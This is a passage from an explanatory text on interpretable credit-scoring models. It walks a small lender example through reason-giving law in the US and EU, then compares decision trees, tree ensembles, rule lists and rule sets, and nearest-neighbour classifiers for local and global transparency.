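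The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. On the lender's card, only X's combination of 20 and 25 gives exactly 45. Compared with X, G is 20 points short on income and level on debt, and H is 25 points short on debt. Both methods therefore give income as G's only reason, if the eight borrowers stand in for all applicants. The CFPB also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. Measuring from the maximum might not qualify in G's case, since it adds a reason that neither listed method would give.

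The duty concerns one decision, and the explanation can contain very little detail. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". G's letter could give "income" as the reason without mentioning the points, the pass mark or the income that would have been enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender must give the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to repaying a loan. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses the loan on other grounds, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

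European law requires more, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives anyone subject to an automated decision a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated check, although, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

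The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires the agency to explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to a summary by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, she must be able to tell which of her personal data the agency used.

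This is still a right to an explanation of one decision, but the explanation has to cover some of the model's general workings. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a duty to explain rather than to disclose the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets are at stake. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The lender could probably satisfy the ruling by telling G that income earned 0 points and debt 25, that the pass mark was 45, and that an income of 4 would have been enough.

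The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right, too, concerns a single decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably add most where a loan officer makes the decision with help from a score and the GDPR right may not apply.

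Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules for credit systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change. The article may still have little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act will also generally apply to systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a lender could keep using its present model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

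### Duties that concern the whole model

Article 13 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*) requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. This design rule concerns the whole model, though it is partly meant to help lenders interpret individual scores. It does not require global transparency, only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. For credit systems, Article 13 has been postponed to 2 December 2027.

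In the United States, the main document on checking whole models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three banking regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends that independent experts examine a model's design, assumptions and data, normally before the bank uses it. It also recommends that the bank then compare the model's predictions with what happens and keep monitoring the model as the bank's customers and the economy change. For the lender's card, this would mean checking whether people with 45 points repay as often as expected, and whether the jump of 20 points at an income of 4 is reasonable.

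A bank can follow this guidance without having a globally transparent model. Where theoretical analysis is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance specifically on credit-scoring models.

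The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A scorecard that a loan officer wrote from experience would probably fall outside it, while a card with the same points derived from a logistic regression would count as a model. The two cards would be equally transparent, but the statistical one would come with evidence that validators could use to check its points.

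## Decision trees

A scorecard uses every feature for every applicant. In a decision tree, each answer determines the next test, so some applicants get a decision after a single test. The lender's tree has two tests:

1. Is debt above 5? If so, predict default. If not, go to test 2.
2. Is income 3 or less? If so, predict default. If not, predict repayment.

X has a debt of 4 and an income of 6, so both answers are no and the tree predicts repayment. The tree has three leaves. E, F and H reach the first default leaf, G reaches the second, and A, B, C and D reach the repayment leaf. The tree makes the same decisions as the lender's original scorecard.

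### Growing a tree

Most algorithms grow trees greedily. They try every possible test on the training cases, keep the one that separates the classes best, and repeat the process within each of the two resulting groups. One common measure of separation, described by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, is entropy. For a group in which a share p of the borrowers defaulted, the entropy is

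H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A group's entropy is 0 if everyone in it had the same outcome and 1 if exactly half defaulted. The algorithm picks the test whose two groups have the lowest average entropy, weighted by group size.

| First test | Borrowers with a yes | Borrowers with a no | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 5 | 3 defaulted | 1 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0.45 |
| Debt above 2 | 4 defaulted, 1 repaid | 3 repaid | 0.45 |
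| Income 3 or less | 2 defaulted | 2 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0.69 |
| Income 5 or less | 3 defaulted, 1 repaid | 1 defaulted, 3 repaid | 0.81 |

The two debt tests have the same score but lead to different trees. After "debt above 5", one more test completes the tree, which has three leaves. After "debt above 2", B is in a group with four defaulters, and no single test separates B from all of them, so the tree needs at least four leaves. A greedy algorithm cannot detect this difference because it scores each test without regard to later ones.

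### One path and all the leaves

The local size of a tree is at most its depth, the number of tests on its longest path. Its global size can double with each extra level, up to 2ᵈ leaves at depth d:

| Depth | Most leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

A person who takes one second per test could trace an applicant through a tree of depth 20 in 20 seconds. Spending one second on each leaf of a full tree of that depth would take 12 days.

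In practice, deep trees have far fewer leaves than this maximum, because every leaf needs at least one training case. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a tree for data on fatal road accidents, with a depth of 60 and 9,969 nodes. One of its paths has 29 tests, which a person could check in a few minutes. About half of the nodes are leaves, and reading them all at one minute each would take 83 hours.

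Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which users rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, users preferred deep ones to shallow ones, perhaps because the deep ones are more lopsided, so many cases reach a leaf after only one or two tests.

### Unnecessary conditions on a path

G has an income of 2 and a debt of 3, so G's path is "debt is not above 5, and income is 3 or less". The debt condition is unnecessary, because the tree would also predict default if G's debt were above 5. As on the scorecard, income alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

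The lender could shorten G's path by testing income first, but then H's path would contain an unnecessary income condition. Izza and colleagues prove that no order of tests avoids this problem when any one of several conditions is enough for a prediction. If a lender has ten separate grounds for refusal, its tree must have a path that rules out nine of them before testing the tenth, even though the tenth is enough for refusal by itself.

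A computer can remove unnecessary conditions quickly. It lets one feature on the path take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different prediction becomes reachable. If not, it drops that feature and tries the next. For G, letting debt vary makes only another default leaf reachable, so debt can be dropped, but letting income vary makes the repayment leaf reachable, so income has to stay. The result is a reason from which no other feature can be removed, though it is not always the smallest one. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, the method took well under a second per tree on average.

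They measured how common the problem is in trees from two programs, IAI and ITI, trained on a wide range of public datasets. On average, 47% of the paths in ITI trees and 32% of those in IAI trees had an unnecessary feature, even though they limited the IAI trees to a depth of 6. Results varied widely between datasets. For a lending dataset, 73% of the IAI tree's paths were affected, but for a dataset of handwritten digits none were. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks, surveys and similar publications had at least one such path.

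Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, counted individual conditions and distinguished two kinds of redundancy. A condition can be redundant because another condition on the same path implies it, as "debt above 5" implies "debt above 2". It can also be redundant because of other leaves, as G's debt condition is.

| Trees | Trees with a condition implied by its own path | Trees with a condition unnecessary because of other leaves | Average share of conditions of the second kind, in affected trees |
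|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (greedy) | 123 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 33% |
| IAI (optimised) | 82 of 177 | 135 of 177 | 10% |

Optimising the whole tree therefore seems to reduce redundancy without eliminating it. Redundancy of the second kind also tended to be less common in trees with more classes, which makes sense because a condition like G's is unnecessary only when the other branch leads to the same class.

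Counting the tests on a path exaggerates the redundancy of deep trees, because a deep path often tests the same feature several times. One path in a thyroid-disease tree had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough to fix the prediction. A fairer comparison would use the number of distinct features on the path, a measure of explanation size that *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) attributes to Souza and colleagues.

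Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They are right that a path can be much longer than necessary, but it is still an exact account of how the tree reached its prediction. A person can follow it, so the tree remains locally transparent. A reader cannot tell from the path alone which of its conditions were necessary, because that depends on the rest of the tree. Finding out requires checking only one other leaf for G, but in a tree with thousands of leaves, people need software to do it.

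Pruning, which cuts branches off a tree, does not solve the problem. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relevance-Aware Rule* that every remaining leaf keeps all the conditions on its path. Their shortcut is to remove a condition if the other branch of its test leads straight to a leaf with the same prediction. This removes G's debt condition. On a small table of weather data, the shortcut removed 5 of a tree's 23 conditions and an exact check removed 7, both without changing any predictions.

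Hong and colleagues also warn that an unnecessary condition may still carry information about risk. Suppose 60% of applicants with low incomes and low debts default, compared with 90% of those with low incomes and high debts. The debt condition would not affect the decision to refuse either group, but it would matter if the lender used the tree to set interest rates.

Another solution is to rewrite the tree as a simplified logical formula, as *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) does. The debt-first and income-first trees both become "default if debt is above 5 or income is 3 or less". G's explanation is then income alone, whichever tree the lender started with.

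### Surveying the whole tree

Even a tree with few leaves can be hard to understand as a whole, because leaves with the same prediction may be far apart. An auditor who wants to know which applicants the lender refuses has to find every leaf that predicts default and combine the paths that lead to them.

A tree may also need to repeat the same tests in several branches. Suppose the lender decides to approve anyone who has both a guarantor and a steady job, whatever their income and debt. These two tests must be added at both of the original tree's default leaves, so the tree grows from three leaves to seven. Each further pair of conditions that is enough for approval needs twice as many copies as the pair before it. With five pairs, the tree has 63 leaves, although the rule fits on five short lines and no path has more than ten tests. To change the last pair, the lender would have to edit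 the tree in 16 places.

A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. If B were missing from the lender's records, the single test "debt above 2" would separate the other seven borrowers perfectly. The algorithm would stop there, and the lender would refuse X, who has a debt of 4. If G were missing instead, the single test would be "debt above 5", and the lender would approve X.

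One borrower matters a lot in a dataset of eight. In a large dataset, one case has less influence on the first test, but the lower branches may still depend on a few cases. Many trees can also be almost equally good. On a dataset of home-equity loans, Babbar and colleagues found 528 trees that scored within 0.01 of the best possible score, which combined the error rate with a penalty for the number of leaves. When so many trees score almost the same, a slightly different sample could easily change which one is best.

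### Optimal sparse trees

Instead of choosing one test at a time, some recent methods search for the tree with the lowest overall score:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

Here λ is the penalty for each leaf. On the lender's data, the best tree depends on this penalty:

| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Score with λ = 0.05 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
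| Always predict repayment | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Test only for debt above 5 | 1 of 8 | 2 | 0.225 | **0.525** |
| The lender's tree | 0 | 3 | **0.15** | 0.60 |
| Test first for debt above 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Finding the best tree is NP-hard in general. The fastest exact methods discard partial trees once it is clear that they cannot beat the best tree found so far. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

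In theory the gap can be much larger. Suppose people default when exactly one of two yes/no features is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature predicts default by itself, so testing either one alone gives a greedy algorithm no improvement, but a tree that tests both is always right.

Babbar and colleagues propose SPLIT, a method that searches thoroughly near the root and greedily further down, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. They found that greedy choices near the leaves reduce accuracy only slightly. SPLIT was often more than 100 times as fast as exact methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy. On bicycle rental data, it took about 10 seconds, while an exact method took about 1,000.

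Izza and colleagues list the size and accuracy of some published trees, which were built with four methods. CART is greedy, and the other three search for optimal trees. Two of those three, OSDT and GOSDT, use the leaf penalty.

| Dataset | Method | Leaves | Accuracy | Paths with an unnecessary feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 (artificial) | BinOCT | 7 | 91% | 28% |
| Monk 1 (artificial) | OSDT | 7 | 100% | 57% |
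| Tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 8 | 77% | 75% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 83% | 75% |
| Monk 2 (artificial) | CART | 16 | 69% | 62% |
| Monk 2 (artificial) | GOSDT | 9 | 73% | 55% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | OSDT | 5 | 67% | 60% |

On Monk 2, the optimal tree was more accurate than the greedy tree and had little more than half as many leaves. This is a single comparison on a puzzle dataset, but it shows that a smaller tree is not always less accurate. The optimal sparse trees were all small enough to survey, but more than half of their paths had an unnecessary feature.

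Other methods collect many near-optimal trees instead of returning one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a method that uses a leaf penalty to keep the trees small. A lender could then choose the tree whose tests make the most sense to its staff.

### When many trees vote

Developers often combine many trees to improve accuracy. In a random forest, each tree votes and the majority decides. Boosted trees work similarly, but some votes count for more than others. Suppose the lender uses three trees with one test each, and each predicts default if the answer is yes:

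- Is debt above 5?
- Is debt above 2?
- Is income 3 or less?

Each tree misclassifies at least one past borrower, but the majority vote classifies all eight correctly. X gets two votes for repayment and one for default. The combined rule is "default if debt is above 5, or if debt is above 2 and income is 3 or less", which does not appear in any of the three trees. Unlike the lender's single tree, the vote approves someone with an income of 1 and no debt.

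With hundreds of trees, nobody could work out the combined rule by hand. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines when a computer can still explain individual predictions, using five tasks: checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, finding the smallest sufficient reason, finding the smallest set of features whose change can reverse the prediction, counting how often the prediction stays the same when some features are fixed, and calculating Shapley values. Only finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard for a single tree, but all five tasks are hard for a vote among trees with no limit on the number of trees.

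Bassan and colleagues prove that the five tasks remain hard when there are many trees, even if none exceeds a fixed size. The difficulty comes from combining the votes, because many small trees can together represent a complicated logical formula.

If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five tasks take polynomial time. Every applicant reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so a computer can go through the possible combinations of leaves and work out the vote for each. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations, a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the trees when k is fixed. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, as it is for one tree, but a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. Fixing the number of models does not help in the same way with linear models, because checking a sufficient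 reason is already coNP-complete when only two of them vote.

"Polynomial" can still mean impractical:

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 4 | about 10⁶⁰ |

Bassan and colleagues also show that if each tree has at most a fixed number of leaves, the running time depends much less on the number of features. They suggest that this makes explanations efficient even for arbitrarily large ensembles, but this cannot hold for arbitrarily many trees, because the running time still grows exponentially with the number of trees.

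They advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. This can also make a prediction easier to trace by hand. Five trees of depth 10 require at most 50 tests per applicant, while 100 trees of depth 2 require up to 200. However, the five deep trees could have 5,120 leaves in total, too many for an auditor to survey.

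## Rule lists and rule sets

The lender's tree can end after either of its two tests, so the lender can also write it as a rule list:

1. If debt is above 5, predict default.
2. Else, if income is 3 or less, predict default.
3. Else, predict repayment.

In a rule list, the first rule that matches an applicant determines the classification, and the rules below it have no effect. H, with a debt of 8, stops at rule 1. X, with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, reaches rule 3.

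The rules in a rule set have no order. Every matching rule applies, so the model needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote. It also needs a default class for applicants whom no rule matches.

### What "else" leaves out

Rule 3 has no conditions of its own, but the lender uses it only when rules 1 and 2 don't apply. The lender approves X because X's debt is at most 5 and X's income is at least 4.

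In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) object to lists mainly because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has covered. In one of their lists, learned from medical records, the third rule predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. This rule is never applied to a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness, because the first rule has already predicted lung cancer. The second rule also excludes everyone at risk of depression.

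For this reason, they measure the length of a rule in a list by counting its own conditions and all the conditions above it. In a list of 20 rules with two conditions each, the last rule has a length of 40. That is a fair measure of how much a person has to read, but the explanation of why the last rule applies can be shorter. A two-condition rule fails if either condition does, so the explanation needs only 21 conditions: one failed condition from each of the 19 earlier rules, plus the last rule's own two.

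Earlier rules matter less if they predict the same class. As in the tree, G's income is a sufficient reason by itself, because rule 1 would also have predicted default. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) considers a model uninterpretable if its own justification can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason. Long lists can fail this test, as deep trees do. *No silver bullet* requires that a person can find a correct reason with nothing unnecessary in it by reading the model, without software. This takes a few seconds with the lender's list but could be very hard with a long list whose rules alternate between classes.

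*Directional Decision Lists* (2015), by contrast, calls the decision process of a list completely transparent and finds classifiers that average several rules less intuitive. Lists do have the advantage that exactly one rule decides each case, and a person can find it by reading from the top. They are therefore most locally transparent for cases decided by a rule near the top.

### Rules without an order

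The same policy as a set is:

- If debt is above 5, predict default.
- If income is 3 or less, predict default.
- If debt is 5 or less and income is 4 or more, predict repayment.

Each rule is true by itself. The third is a complete reason for approving X, and an auditor can read the first two to learn whom the lender refuses. The only drawback is that the third rule must state the conditions that "else" supplied in the list.

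Describing a lender's refusals can take many more rules than describing its approvals. Suppose the lender has five pairs of conditions and approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one pair. Five rules describe the approvals. A refused applicant has failed at least one condition in every pair. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose one condition from each pair, so describing the refusals takes 32 rules, each listing five failed conditions.

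Some learning programs avoid this by describing one class and leaving the other as the default. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) criticises two of them, RIPPER and IMLI, because they cannot give a succinct explanation to people in the default class. If the lender had rules only for approvals, it could tell refused applicants only that no rule matched.

Rules in a set can also overlap. F, with an income of 3 and a debt of 6, matches both default rules. Both predict default, so the prediction is clear, and either rule is a sufficient reason for it. Overlap of this kind mostly affects the global view, because an auditor can't add up the cases under each rule to get the total. The debt rule covers three past borrowers and the income rule covers two, but only four borrowers defaulted.

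Overlap between rules for different classes causes more trouble. Suppose the third rule were "if income is 6 or more, predict repayment". H, with an income of 7 and a debt of 8, would match this rule and the debt rule. Lakkaraju and colleagues settle such conflicts with each rule's F1 score on the training data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the rule's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the rule covers. The debt rule has a precision of 1 and a recall of ¾, so its F1 score is 0.86. The income rule has ¾ for both, so its F1 score is 0.75. The debt rule has the higher score, so the model predicts default for H.

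If the default class is repayment, this set makes the same decision as the original for all 121 possible applicants, but it is less transparent both locally and globally. H's reason now includes two scores that don't appear in the rules. An auditor who relied only on the rule "if income is 6 or more, predict repayment" would be wrong about everyone with a high income and a high debt. The auditor would have to compare 100 pairs of rules to find such conflicts in a set with ten rules for each class.

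In the experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues, between 14% and 22% of cases needed the tie-break or the default class. No single rule fully explains the prediction in those cases.

### Learning a list and learning a set

Many programs begin by collecting combinations of conditions that are common in the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues used combinations found in at least 1% of cases, both for their own rule sets and for Bayesian decision lists, a rival method.

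A Bayesian method scores a list by multiplying the probability it gives to the recorded outcomes by a prior probability, which favours a chosen number of rules and a chosen number of conditions per rule. If the chosen number of rules is 2 and the prior is a Poisson distribution, a list with two rules before the final "else" has 7.5 times the prior probability of a list with five. The longer list must therefore make the recorded outcomes at least 7.5 times as probable to match the shorter one's score. The program searches by proposing small random changes to a list, such as swapping two rules, and is more likely to accept changes that improve its score.

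For sets, Lakkaraju and colleagues maximise a weighted score that rewards:

- few rules;
- few conditions in total;
- little overlap between rules for the same class;
- little overlap between rules for different classes;
- at least one rule for each class;
- few cases that a rule covers wrongly;
- many cases that at least one rule covers correctly.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method uses a local search whose result is guaranteed to score, on average, at least about two-fifths of the maximum. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the method keeps the score positive by subtracting each penalty from a large constant, so even a set with no rules can score well. For example, with eight borrowers, equal weights and ten candidate combinations of up to two conditions, the empty set scores at least 99% of the maximum.

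The search still found small sets in practice. These are the results for 150,743 patients with six diseases, where an accuracy score (AUC) of 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect:

| Method | Form | Rules | Average rule length | Diseases with a rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Set | 12 | 3.2 | 6 | 61.2 |
| CN2 | Set | 38 | 9.8 | 6 | 64.8 |
| Bayesian decision list | List | 11 | 8.5 | 4 | 59.2 |
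| CBA | List | 32 | 8.6 | 6 | 63.0 |

The Bayesian list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. The lengths for lists are supposed to include all the conditions above each rule, but the figure for CBA can't include them, since 32 rules with at least one condition each would then average at least 16.5 conditions. The new sets were clearly smaller than CN2's but somewhat less accurate.

*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) later tested the method on 15 datasets with less success. The published code was too slow to use with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On most datasets the method was less accurate than other rule-set methods, even though the testers chose some of its settings using the test results.

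### Few rules in total or few rules per case

*Rule Generation for Classification* measures global transparency by the total number of rules and local transparency by the average number that match each case, along with the length of the rules in both cases. Its own method, RUG, produces a rule set in which every matching rule casts a weighted vote. The paper compares RUG with other models on 395,492 loans from LendingClub, first with small models and then with models tuned for accuracy:

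| Model | Rules in total | Rules per loan | Conditions per rule | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 4 | 1 | at most 2 | 81.4% |
| Small RUG set | 6 | 1.05 | 2 | 87.7% |
| Tuned tree | 1,084 | 1 | 14.8 on average | 95.1% |
| Tuned RUG set | 37 | 6.67 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Tuned random forest | 506,181 | 200 | at most 15 | 95.3% |

The small RUG set has good global and local transparency, since an auditor can read all six rules and most applicants match only one. The tuned models show why the number of rules per case is not enough to measure local transparency. The tree, where each leaf is a rule, uses one rule per loan and the RUG set uses nearly seven, but the tree's rules are much longer. Multiplying rules per loan by average rule length gives about 15 conditions per loan for the tree and 13 for the RUG set. This comparison is rough because the tree's average counts each leaf once,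 however many loans reach it. The two models differ much more in global transparency, since the RUG set's 37 rules contain 74 conditions and the tree's 1,084 rules contain about 16,000.

Counting conditions also ignores the effort of combining the rules' votes. An applicant who matches seven rules has to add up their weights to see how the model reached its prediction, as with a linear model, while the tree's single rule is long but requires no arithmetic.

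RUG chooses the weights by minimising

training error + λ × sum of (cost of rule × weight of rule).

A rule's cost can be its number of conditions, which favours short rules across the model but does not directly limit how many rules match each applicant. To limit that, the lender could set a rule's cost to the number of past borrowers it covers. In the lender's original set, these costs are 3, 2 and 4, which gives nine matches for eight borrowers, or 1.125 rules per borrower. But this cost would also favour narrow rules, and the model might then need more of them. Improving local transparency in this way could therefore make the model harder to survey.

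Work on exact methods has also begun to consider single predictions. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* minimises the total number of conditions in a set and leaves average rule length for future work. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* instead evaluates models by how much information is needed to explain a given prediction.

### People reading lists and sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues also asked people to read rule lists and rule sets learned in their experiments. On multiple-choice questions about which cases belong to which class, people were 17% more accurate and 22% faster with sets than with lists. When they described a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate with sets, used 74% fewer words and took 71% less time.

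The written descriptions suggest why. For both kinds of model, people usually wrote the conditions for a class as separate alternatives. This is correct for a set, but it leaves out that in a list, a rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Someone who described the lender's approvals this way would have nothing to write, because rule 3 has no conditions of its own.

Both tasks are about whole classes, so the study is better evidence on global than on local transparency. Someone who only has to find the prediction for X might do just as well with a rule list as with a rule set, since they can stop at the first rule that matches. The study also compared models from two learning methods, and the models may have differed in more than their use of "else".

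Few later studies have compared rule sets with rule lists. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) tested sets in which one condition can allow several values of a feature, and found that people used them more accurately and quickly than rival rule models. In a small study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked faster with a tree or a list than with a neural network, and rated the tree and the list easier to use and interpret. Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of rule sets but did not test lists. The evidence that sets have an advantage over lists still comes mainly from the 2016 study, by the researchers who designed the sets.

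### When exact reasons are hard to find

Rules are easy to read, but computing exact explanations for them can be harder than for decision trees. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study this for models with yes/no features. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. For a single rule list or rule set, finding one is coNP-hard, even if every rule is short.

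Explaining a rule set's prediction can be computationally hard. Suppose every rule in a set predicts default, and applicants who match no rule get a loan. If the rules together cover every possible applicant, the model always predicts default and no feature is needed to explain a refusal. Checking this requires searching for a possible applicant who fails at least one condition in every rule. With three conditions per rule, this search is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Finding any counterfactual for a refused applicant is equally hard, because the counterfactual would be such an applicant.

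Ordyniak and colleagues then use parameterized complexity to ask which restrictions make the problems manageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time at most f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k is some quantity that may be small in practice. f can grow very fast, but it does not depend on n.

| What is small | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest counterfactual change |
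|---|---|---|
| The number of rules | Tractable | Tractable |
| The explanation | Hard | Hard |
| The explanation and the length of each rule | Hard | Tractable |

A small number of rules helps with every kind of explanation in the paper. An applicant who matches none of ten rules with three conditions each must fail one condition per rule, and there are only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose the failed conditions. The paper's general algorithm is much less practical because its running time depends on a measure of the model's structure that the proof bounds by 3 × 2³ʳ for r rules, or about 3 billion for ten rules.

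The method for finding counterfactuals is more usable. It picks a rule for the other class and changes the features that keep the applicant from matching it. If an earlier rule still applies, the method tries changing each feature in that rule in turn. With at most three conditions per rule and at most four changes, there are at most 81 sequences of choices for each target rule. Trying every set of four features out of 40 would take 91,390 attempts.

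The paper also covers global explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee a class for every applicant who has them. In the lender's set, "debt above 5" is one, and a reader can see it directly in the rules. In general, the hard part is ensuring that every condition in the explanation is necessary. For single models, the results for global explanations match those for sufficient reasons in the table.

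These results don't mean that trees are better overall, because running time is measured against the size of the model. A tree can be much larger than a rule set that makes the same decisions, as it is for the policy with five pairs of conditions.

### Short rules that hold for every recorded case

Rules can also summarise a single prediction of another model. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for a short rule that applies to the case being explained and that no recorded prediction contradicts. For example, the explanation for a loan applicant might be that the model predicted default for all 500 people in the records whose credit history was shorter than five years.

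To find such a rule, a computer lists conditions that the applicant meets and, for each one, the recorded cases with the opposite prediction that it excludes. It then picks the fewest conditions that together exclude all of those cases, and loosens the thresholds to cover as many recorded cases as possible. Borrower A had an income of 8 and a debt of 2. None of the four refused borrowers had a debt of 2 or less, so one condition is enough for the rule "everyone with a debt of 2 or less was approved", which covers A, C and D.

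Rudin and Shaposhnik tried the method on 9,871 home-equity credit applications with several types of model, including nearest neighbours and random forests. With continuous features, the rules had 2.1 conditions on average and covered 1,020 recorded cases. In 95% of cases, three conditions or fewer were enough.

However, a rule can hold for every recorded case but fail for other possible inputs to the model. The lender would refuse someone with an income of 1 and no debt, but none of the eight borrowers fits that description. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) call a rule "data consistent" if it holds for every recorded case and "globally consistent" if it holds for every possible input. On census income data, 97.4% of the rules checked only against the records failed for some possible input.

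Their remedy is to search for a counterfactual that leaves the features in the rule unchanged. For A's rule, the search could find an applicant with a debt of 2 and an income of 3, whom the lender refuses. The program then adds a condition on income and gets "income of at least 8 and debt of at most 2". This rule holds for every applicant, but it is longer and covers only A among the past borrowers. The remedy fails when the search misses counterexamples. In the experiments in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, 23% of one version's rules for a large neural network were still false for this reason.

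The 97.4% figure probably overstates how often applicants would notice a problem, because the test allows any combination of feature values, including ones that no real person has. The test still shows that these rules summarize past decisions rather than describe the model.

A rule may also cite a feature that the model doesn't use, if the feature happens to fit the recorded predictions, like the explanation that cited race in Rudin's rearrest example. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" for this reason. Such a rule can assure applicants that the lender treated similar people alike, but it doesn't give them local transparency, because it may be unrelated to how the model reached its prediction.

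*Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the requirement further by allowing some exceptions among the recorded cases, so that a rule can cover more people. An applicant could then meet someone who satisfied the same rule but got the opposite decision, which Rudin and Shaposhnik had set out to prevent.

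## k-nearest neighbours

The models so far condense the lender's records into weights, points, tests or rules. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier simply keeps the records. To classify an applicant, it measures the distance to every stored case, finds the k closest and predicts the most common outcome among them. A common choice is straight-line distance:

distance = √((difference in income)² + (difference in debt)²).

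Suppose the lender sets k to 5. X has an income of 6 and a debt of 4. The last column shows the distances if X's debt were 5 instead.

| Borrower | Outcome | Distance from X | Distance if X's debt were 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Repaid | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| A | Repaid | 2.83 | 3.61 |
| D | Repaid | 2.83 | 3.61 |
| C | Repaid | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| E | Defaulted | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| F | Defaulted | 3.61 | 3.16 |
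| G | Defaulted | 4.12 | 4.47 |
| H | Defaulted | 4.12 | 3.16 |

X's five nearest neighbours are B, A, D, C and E, who vote 4 to 1 for repayment. If X's debt were 5, the five nearest would be B, E, F, H and either A or D, who are equally far away and both repaid. The model would then predict default by 3 votes to 2.

### Why and what if

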